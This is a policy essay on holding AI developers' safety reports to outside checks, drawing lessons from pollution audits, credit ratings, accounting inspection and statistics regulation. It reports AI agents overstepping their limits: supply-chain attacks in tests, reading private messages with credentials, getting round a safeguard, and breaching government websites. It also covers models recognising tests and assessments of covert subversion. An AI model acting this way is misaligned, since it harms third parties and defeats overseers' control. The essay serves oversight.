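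The investigators admit in a footnote that they worried their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the worry. But an investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have had that worry, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

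One reader, commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. The commenter thought the law should require this for incidents above some level of severity if companies wouldn't agree to it. That seems right for an incident on this scale, but the law would also have to protect trade secrets, which OpenAI protected here by controlling the text.

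### AISI and OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra stayed within limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, besides the test behind the launch page's 0% figure, OpenAI ran a simulation of 54,218 tasks and recorded 34 serious flags for misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's flagged cases included using a credential to read private messages and getting round a safeguard. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

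On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, AISI published a contrary result. In its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. AISI had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers off, and no real organisation was harmed.

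Both sets of results can be correct. OpenAI's 34 flags in 54,218 tasks is about one in 1,600, an average over many kinds of work. AISI built a situation in which an attack would help the model. If one in 10,000 of OpenAI's tasks had resembled that situation, a failure rate of 29.2% would have added only one or two flags to OpenAI's total. A model can therefore improve on average while getting much worse in a rare but dangerous situation, and a report that gives only the average will not show this.

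OpenAI's figures are probably the better guide for ordinary customers, whose version of Astra has its safeguards on. AISI's are more relevant to people who use the model with fewer restrictions, including OpenAI staff and approved security researchers. Neither set of figures measures how often such attacks happen in real use, and OpenAI may have changed the model between AISI's tests and the release.

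OpenAI had already qualified its claims by the time AISI published. In a change log entry for 9 September in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the remaining failures and the signs that the model recognises tests. This is a good correction, and AISI's result is an example of the problem it describes. There is no public evidence that AISI prompted the change.

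AISI could publish its finding, which many evaluators could not do. But no British law let it delay the launch or require OpenAI to include the finding in the system card. Anyone who bought access in the first three weeks had only OpenAI's side of the comparison, and later buyers who read only the launch page would still have missed AISI's finding.

### Pledges and agreements since September

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic went first and chose Accenture. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 12 September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems.

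On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, so a company that picks a lenient auditor, or never appoints one, breaks no law. This fits the White House's preference for an industry that polices itself, which Curi had described earlier that month.

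The agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November are narrower than Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations and has sections on dispute resolution, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Each organisation has its own subject:

- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, will assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would notice.
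- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI also intends to have it test the company's monitoring again.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests of model behaviour that OpenAI runs late in training.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

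The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, a fair description since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, according to NPR.

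Apollo's assignment is the most useful of the four for judging safety reports because it tests specific claims that could turn out to be false: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

Apollo also has better terms than evaluators had in the summer. METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

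| | Monitoring pilot | Hugging Face investigation | Apollo's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Length | Three weeks | Six days on site | Four months |
| What the public gets | A broad summary of a 61-page report | A 91-page report | Two reports |
| Can OpenAI redact? | Yes, sensitive information | Yes, non-public information | It can request it, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
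| Can evaluators discuss the redactions? | Not independently | Yes, in agreed language or a general statement | Yes, including their effect on the conclusions |

The improvement in the last two rows matters more than the extra time. If OpenAI removes the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can tell readers about the removal and how much it weakens the published case.

The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that her team had skipped a safety test, Apollo would have to find records of this or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the engineer had said. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact.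 It also means OpenAI will hear about many of the awkward things its staff say, which may make them less willing to say them.

Reuters reported in October that AI developers worry about embedded evaluators taking secrets to rivals, according to CNA. In the summer pilot, OpenAI's staff accompanied the evaluators on site, and the evaluators used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. Such precautions are reasonable for source code but harder to justify for employees' safety concerns, which are of little commercial use to a rival.

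Embedded evaluators can affect policy without any power over the company. In November, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development, which prompted new calls for regulation. Anthropic didn't have to change anything in response, but legislators and the public learned something they couldn't have learned from a benchmark score.

### What British MPs want instead

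On 18 November 2026 the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that Britain shouldn't rely on this kind of cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises AISI's work as invaluable but says voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public body and the company disagree about whether a model is safe. The Astra results show how the last of these problems might arise, since AISI and OpenAI could each defend their own findings but only OpenAI could decide what to do.

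The MPs identified ten gaps in British safeguards. Besides model access, the gaps include the lack of independent checks on safety claims, compulsory incident reporting, and any power to restrict or halt a model. Developers told the committee they wouldn't release an unsafe model. But the evidence showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage staff from raising concerns. Both also make an evaluator's interviews with staff less informative.

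The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to provide evidence for their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. A new regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or block a release, and suspend a service if nobody could control its risks. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

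Keeping the regulator separate from AISI is sensible, because developers may share more with scientists who can't punish them. But the separation could only be partial. If AISI's evidence can lead to a ban, developers will be more cautious with its testers than they are now, so the bill would need to give AISI a legal right of access to make up for the goodwill it might lose.

The power to pause training would be hard to use because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, which a company with many customers there would take seriously. But it would struggle to stop a training run in California, and could do even less about a model whose weights anyone can download.

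Ministers have so far promised less than the committee asked for. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will "legislate wherever necessary" and is looking at how companies should report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told ITPro that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

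On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham read senior MPs a letter in which AISI said that AI abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*, he wants countries to agree that independent experts can check how developers manage risk. He hopes to conclude an agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The committee had warned that work on an international agreement mustn't delay safeguards at home.

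IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Burnham has offered developers AISI's help in evaluating their models, and that the institute is expected to publish proposals for international technical standards. Developers can decline the offer.

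## What do other fields show about outside checks?

Other fields have already given outside checkers some of the legal powers that British MPs want for AI checkers, and some of those fields have measured the results. The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors, then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements.

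### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the state could disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

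Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of these for a new system that ran for two years, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

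- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the result.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

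Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors reported legal readings about 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks did.

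The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors signing up can't be the reason for the drop. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41, so the true effect could be very small. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

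Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished offenders. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour mainly where factories had reason to fear these penalties.

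The trial tested the four parts together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers didn't randomise that part separately. They also warn that the re-checkers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer. They put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call these figures "far from definitive".

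### Why AI is harder to re-check than smoke

California's new auditor laws are much like Gujarat's old system. Both have rules on conflicts of interest, but the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. Gujarat's experience is a good reason to doubt that such rules are enough, and it supports the suggestion by California's experts that the state assign evaluations.

The re-checks are harder to apply to AI. Two laboratories that sample the same chimney by the same method should get similar numbers. Some AI results are repeatable in this way. An outside team could rerun the tests behind a random fifth of the benchmark scores in a system card, using the same model, harness and scoring rule. That would catch a developer that had invented a score or published a lucky run.

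But many AI risks have no agreed way to measure them. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied enormously depending on how it counted cheating. A second team that copied METR's usual rule might get the same figure without showing that the rule was right. A re-check also doesn't help much if the model recognises both as tests. Gujarat had a milder version of this problem, because factories knew the audit dates and could run their filters on the day. The surprise visits dealt with that, but a model can recognise even an unannounced test from its contents.

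Paying auditors for accuracy requires a true answer to compare their reports with. Without one, it would reward auditors for agreeing with the re-checkers, even if both had missed the same danger. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist Rahman, in which the person who hires the auditor secretly changes something and checks whether the auditor reports it. A state institute could do this by planting a known fault in a model. It would learn which auditors can find that kind of fault, but not whether they would find faults of a kind nobody had thought of.

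Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat's trial used 42 audit firms in its first year. Far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of them. Assignments lasting several years would probably suit AI better than yearly ones, because auditors need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors.

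### Credit ratings and the power of repeat business

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies and banks that issued bonds usually paid the agencies that rated them. A good rating made a bond easier to sell, and regulators in many countries relied on ratings. Issuers therefore had good reason to look for a generous agency, which gave agencies good reason to rate bonds generously.

Nobody has tested this arrangement in a randomised experiment, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest it biased ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities built from pools of loans. The agency's surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its ratings team, which was closer to the business, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the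 same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

The first of these findings is especially relevant to AI auditing. It suggests that people at the agency could see the risk but that commercial pressure kept their view out of the published rating, a problem that hiring more skilled evaluators wouldn't fix.

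In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that issuers would pay them up front. This made it harder for an issuer to withhold the fee from an agency that gave a bad rating, but the issuer could still choose another agency next time. California's SB 813 has the same weakness, even though it forbids fees that depend on an audit's result.

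Researchers can eventually check credit ratings against thousands of bonds that either defaulted or didn't, and see which agency was too generous. Nobody can wait for a series of AI catastrophes to judge AI auditors the same way, so a lenient auditor could keep its good reputation for much longer. The pressure to be lenient will also grow if customers, insurers or regulators start to require a clean audit.

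### Inspecting the auditors

After a series of accounting scandals, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to supervise the auditors of public companies. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the PCAOB decides who may audit them, inspects the audits and can impose fines. It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least once every three years, and it must publish a report on each inspection.

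*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits in which the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
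| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Results are worse elsewhere. The PCAOB put the deficiency rate for all the firms it inspected at 39% in 2024, down from 46% the year before. In 2025 its inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). More than two decades of supervision have not made poor audits rare.

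These rates overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors mostly choose audits that look risky. They also measure how well auditors do their work, not how truthful companies are. The PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong.

In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, questions whether the steep fall in 2025 is entirely good news. He calculates that if the earlier trend had continued, the combined rate for the four largest firms would have been 14% to 17% rather than 8%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and required it to reduce staff. Firms can challenge findings before publication,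 and Kramer suspects that some succeeded. He admits that this is speculation, because the law keeps the process secret.

EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Deficiency rates could also have fallen because inspectors picked different audits. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so falling rates alone are poor evidence that auditing has improved. Similarly, if an AI watchdog reported fewer faults after losing staff, the drop would be poor evidence that safety had improved.

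AI supervisors could copy one technique from the PCAOB, which keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them if the firm hasn't fixed the problems by then. In March 2026, it released further parts of an earlier report for this reason (PCAOB, 2026). An AI regulator could similarly withhold the details of a weak safeguard while the developer repaired it, though 12 months would be far too long for a model already on sale.

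Other parts of the system would be harder to transfer. PCAOB inspectors compare an auditor's files with detailed professional standards, while AI auditors have few standards to follow. In 2025, the board examined 64 audits at each of the four largest firms. With only a handful of frontier developers, an AI counterpart might have one or two audits per auditor to inspect. It would have to examine each audit in depth, because percentages like those in the table would mean very little with so few audits.

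### Clinical trials and fines that nobody pays

American law requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials to post their results on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing. To enforce this, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a preliminary notice, reviews the case, and may then issue a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that doesn't take adequate corrective action within 30 days of the formal notice risks a fine.

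The possible sanctions are serious. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* lists the loss of federal grants and fines of up to $10,000 for all violations in a single proceeding. Citeline's *The FDA and trial results* adds that continued noncompliance can cost up to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year.

In practice, the FDA rarely goes beyond a preliminary notice. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* reported in spring 2026 that the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021. In the table of formal notices on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page, the column for fine amounts is empty for all eight. When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned for fines, the agency refused, citing its discretion. It did agree to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical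 Trial Reporting*.

An internal FDA analysis (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the studies very likely covered by the reporting duty. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some recipients may have done nothing wrong, since the reminders seem to have reached people with valid permission to delay or with results still under review.

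About 70% of the studies did have results, so the duty isn't useless. Some sponsors presumably report because the law requires it, or because they would have published anyway. Formal notices also seem to get attention, since the FDA's table records a later response letter for six of the eight recipients. But the sponsors with the most to hide are the least likely to respond to a reminder. California's fines under SB 53 could have just as little effect on a reluctant developer if the state never imposes them.

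The FDA can at least count the trials with missing results, because sponsors have to register their trials as well as post results. AI developers don't have to register their safety tests, so nobody can calculate what share of the results they leave out.

A register for AI would have to work differently, though. A clinical trial has patients, a plan and a completion date, while a developer may run thousands of informal tests during training. Registering all of them would make the important ones hard to find. A developer could instead register the tests it plans to rely on in deciding whether to release a model. This would prevent it from quietly dropping a bad result from a planned test, but it could still leave out of the plan a test that might give a bad result.

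### Public correction without fines

Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) checks how public bodies produce and use statistics. It can publish reviews, make public statements, and award an accreditation label that it can later suspend or cancel. It suspended or cancelled the label for 23 sets of statistics in the year to March 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). The report describes no power to fine. The office has about 50 staff and a budget of £4 million for 2026/27. During the year it considered 167 cases about the use of statistics, and it closed half of its cases within 22 days.

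A recent case closely resembles the problems in AI safety reports. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has a data system called the Federated Data Platform, supplied by the American company Palantir. NHS England stated on its *NHS Federated Data Platform uptake and benefits* page that hospitals using one of the platform's tools had treated 111,589 additional patients in operating theatres. The figure came from comparing hospitals before and after they adopted the tool. Hospitals might have treated more patients anyway, for example because they had hired more surgeons, so the comparison didn't show that the software was responsible.

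NHS England added a sentence to this effect on 6 June 2026, but only in its explanation of methods, where few readers would see it. Journalists, members of the public and the campaign group Foxglove complained to the OSR. Foxglove said ministers and Palantir had long claimed that the platform delivered over 100,000 extra operations.

The OSR published its findings on 22 July. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026), NHS England agreed to:

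- put a warning on the main page that the comparisons can't establish cause and effect
- point out any change in its methods when it makes the change
- publish a schedule for releasing figures for individual hospital trusts
- make clear that it hadn't written or verified the case studies on its website.

It had also commissioned an independent evaluation from Imperial College. The Health Foundation (2026), a charity, welcomed the findings the same day. The charity's own analysis of another tool on the platform had found no evidence of measurable improvements in how hospitals discharged patients. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) acknowledged this in a reply.

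The OSR therefore got a prominent correction within about seven weeks of the June change, without a fine or a court case. However, the correction qualified the number rather than removing it, and it didn't automatically reach people who had heard the claim from a minister. In *Ministers must correct record on NHS Palantir claims after stats watchdog criticism*, Foxglove asked ministers to correct the record as well. The OSR said only that it expected ministers to use the figures accurately and would monitor them.

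Public criticism has worked in other cases. Britain's welfare department corrected a press release within three weeks of publishing it, after the OSR raised concerns in public (Markson, 2025, *DWP corrects ‘entirely misleading’ Universal Credit claim*). A politically sensitive complaint can take longer. In June 2026, an opposition politician challenged the government's claim of a £270 billion increase in defence spending. About two months later, the UK Statistics Authority, the OSR's parent body, called the claim "incorrect and misleading" (Markson, 2026, *Stats watchdog*).

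An AI developer might be harder to embarrass than a government department. Departments answer to Parliament, and the Office for Statistics Regulation can work through their professional statisticians, who are supposed to follow its code. A company answers mainly to its investors and customers, and may employ nobody with a similar duty to the public. A developer can also often respond to criticism by publishing fewer figures, which is harder for a public body to do.

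The OSR's method would transfer well to AI safety reporting, because the OSR didn't have to rerun any analysis to see that a before-and-after comparison couldn't prove cause and effect. A similar office with a small staff could, within weeks, ask a developer to report which test harness it used for a benchmark score, or how many trials it ran to get a clean result. But the office couldn't tell whether a model was hiding a dangerous ability, because that would take testing and much deeper access.

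### Should public or private bodies do the checking?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, mainly in the United States. It divides each audit into designing it, collecting the evidence and judging the evidence, and looks at whether a public body or a private firm took each step.

In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only supervise the auditors. Across the nine regimes, public bodies tended to do more when:

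- the information was sensitive
- checking a company's claims was expensive
- the risks were poorly understood
- a failure could seriously harm outsiders
- a few companies dominated the market.

Frontier AI fits all of these fairly well, so Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. They think private firms supervised by a public body could more efficiently audit a developer's management and security and run tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

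The study describes how governments usually arrange these checks but doesn't measure whether the checks work. It assumes that a regime will work if the auditor suits the industry's risks. Some of its measurements are crude. For example, it measures public concern about an industry's risks by counting Google News results. Its recommendations are plausible but have much weaker support than the findings from Gujarat.

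The Gujarat trial also shows that a government doesn't have to collect all the evidence itself. Private auditors did most of the auditing, and they became much more honest once they no longer depended on the factories and someone re-measured a fifth of their readings. This arrangement is a good model for benchmark scores and other AI results that a second team can reproduce. The case for direct public testing is stronger for dangers that nobody can yet measure reliably, because a supervisor can't judge a private auditor's answer unless it can investigate the question itself.

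Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a public body auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States could need hundreds of employees, as nuclear safety and medicines regulators do. That is many times the number of safety staff the AI Office had when enforcement began.

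## When should a body intervene, and by what steps?

An outside body with a few dozen staff can't investigate every safety report, so it needs a procedure for finding the ones that matter and treating their developers fairly. A workable order is to detect a doubtful report, decide whether the suspected fault matters, and question the developer privately. The body would then secure the records, re-test the model, and hear the developer's reply before choosing a response. Finally, it would publish the result and check the repair.

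*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a shorter version. Developers send safety information to government, and officials can respond in four ways: consult specialists elsewhere in government, ask the developer for more information, request or run further tests, or recommend changes to regulatory standards. Officials need secure systems, technical skill, legal authority and independence, and Kolt and colleagues expected governments to take significant time to build this combination. The four responses suit an honest report but are less useful against a misleading one, because none of them corrects what the public has already read.

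### Detecting a doubtful report

A body can find a doubtful report by rerunning the developer's tests, hearing from an insider, or comparing the report with a later incident. Rerunning tests works well for benchmark scores but can't reveal results the developer never published. An employee can reveal those results, and California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at large developers and lets those who win a lawsuit under these protections recover their lawyers' fees.

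Incidents test a report's claims outside the laboratory. If a system card states that a model stays within its authorised limits and the model then breaks into a stranger's server, the developer's tests probably missed something. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, as incidents. GovAI, which researches AI policy, recommends in its September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that lawmakers make near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation or a company's internal use. It points out that the public learned of the summer's incidents from independent researchers, hacked companies, government evaluators and the developers themselves, not from the official reporting systems.

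A body's main choice is how much to search for incidents and how much to wait for reports. Waiting is the usual mistake, because companies still decide how, when and what they report (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Some now volunteer a good deal. OpenAI promised in September to disclose incidents even when nobody was harmed (The Standard, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). Anthropic told the US government that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) adds that the White House then called for immediate disclosure of such incidents and put an official in charge of designing a process for it.

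Outside researchers can also find incidents. In September, Transluce found that apparent OpenAI agents had tried and failed to hack the US Department of Education's website, and OpenAI confirmed it, according to Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed in 2024 that governments combine compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. This would give independent researchers a formal way to report incidents, which the EU's system lacks.

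### Deciding whether the fault matters

A body that searches well will soon have too many leads. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, most of them not known to have caused tangible harm (Mother Jones, *Rest assured*, 2026). A body that opened a full case on each would finish very few.

A fault is material if a correct report could have led someone to a different decision, such as whether to release a model, buy it or add safeguards. The size of an error is a poor guide to whether it is material. If the danger threshold is 20%, a developer that reports 19% when the right figure is 21% wrongly places its model below the threshold, while one that reports 12% instead of 13% has probably misled nobody.

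The body also shouldn't require actual harm before it intervenes. Such a requirement is largely why California's officials concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold. Three American agencies took a better approach in voluntary practices they published on 16 October. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, they define a "control incident" as significant actions by a highly capable agent that breach the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing it.

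Anthropic's visa applications might well qualify, although the State Department didn't process any of them. They would be material to a claim that the model stays within the limits of its tests, but not to a claim about how much the model knows about chemistry.

### Asking in private first

Even a good screen will flag many sound reports, because sound reports are more common than misleading ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 reports mislead, and that a screen catches 8 of them but also flags 9 sound ones:

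| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Of the 17 flagged reports, eight (about 47%) are misleading. If the body publicly rebuked all 17 developers, it would be wrong about nine of them, more than half, and those nine could lose customers or delay useful products. Other developers would learn to write vaguer reports, which a screen is less likely to flag. The body would also lose credibility that it needs to deal with the eight misleading reports.

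As reporting improves, sound reports make up a larger share of those flagged. If only 2 of 100 reports were misleading, a screen with the same error rates would flag about ten sound reports and fewer than two misleading ones.

A private query to the developer is a second filter that takes little effort. The body might ask how many trials the developer ran or which safeguards were on. Suppose the answers lead the body to clear eight of the nine sound reports and, wrongly, one misleading report. Seven of the eight remaining reports are misleading, so a public challenge is now right about 88% of the time.

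Private queries can drag on while customers keep relying on a bad report, so each one needs a short deadline, perhaps five working days. The body should also publish how many queries it sent and how they ended, which it could do in a yearly anonymised summary. The California State Assembly describes a 2025 draft of SB 53 that would have had the attorney general publish such a summary of incident and whistleblower reports.

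A body should warn the public before hearing from the developer only when the danger is urgent. Doing so for all 17 flagged reports would help in eight cases and do unjustified damage in nine. That makes sense only if the harm prevented in each of the eight is more than 9/8 of the damage done in each of the nine. A broken safeguard against bioweapons easily meets this condition, but an inflated coding score falls far short because a week's delay does very little harm.

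OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia shows how long private deliberation can take. One of its agents got into a government health statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI identified the breach in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged the company should have been much faster. He said some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know immediately.

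A body can satisfy both by sending a short warning within a day, limited to what it knows, and sending the analysis later. If it can issue emergency orders, such as the shutdown orders that California's experts propose, it should hear the developer's case as soon as an order takes effect.

### Securing the records

The body's first query should come with a list of records for the developer to preserve. Without this list, a developer that learns of the inquiry may delete something important, even by accident. The list should cover transcripts of every relevant run (including abandoned ones), the harness code, and the messages in which staff discussed the results.

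It should also cover a working copy of the model. Outside investigators couldn't test the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI said it had deactivated that model. GovAI wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve, which would settle most of the list before a dispute began.

GovAI also recommends more reliable attribution, so that investigators can tell which agent took an action. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't reveal until 21 July that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A regulator needs to know whose agents carried out an attack before it can tell which records to secure.

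It can be hard for a body to choose between asking a developer for all its data and accepting a selection. OpenAI's review of past incidents involved 50 petabytes of data, far more than a small body could copy or read. But a developer that makes the selection can accidentally leave things out.

Anthropic had AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts for signs that its models had reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and it disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling records for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January. The best compromise is for the developer to keep all its records unchanged and for the independent body to draw its own random sample from them.

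### Re-testing the model

A body should normally repeat the developer's test to check whether the published figure is accurate, then run a harder one to check whether the developer's conclusion holds. A common mistake is to run only the harder test and treat any difference as proof that the developer's figure was false.

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that its model succeeded in 12 of 100 trials at a dangerous task, and concludes that the model is below the danger threshold of 20%. The body repeats the test and gets much the same result. It then gives the model better tools and prompts, and the model succeeds in 31 of 100 trials.

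| | Successes | 95% interval | Compared with the 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | 12 of 100 | About 7% to 20% | Reaches the threshold at the top |
| Body's harder test | 31 of 100 | About 23% to 41% | Entirely above it |

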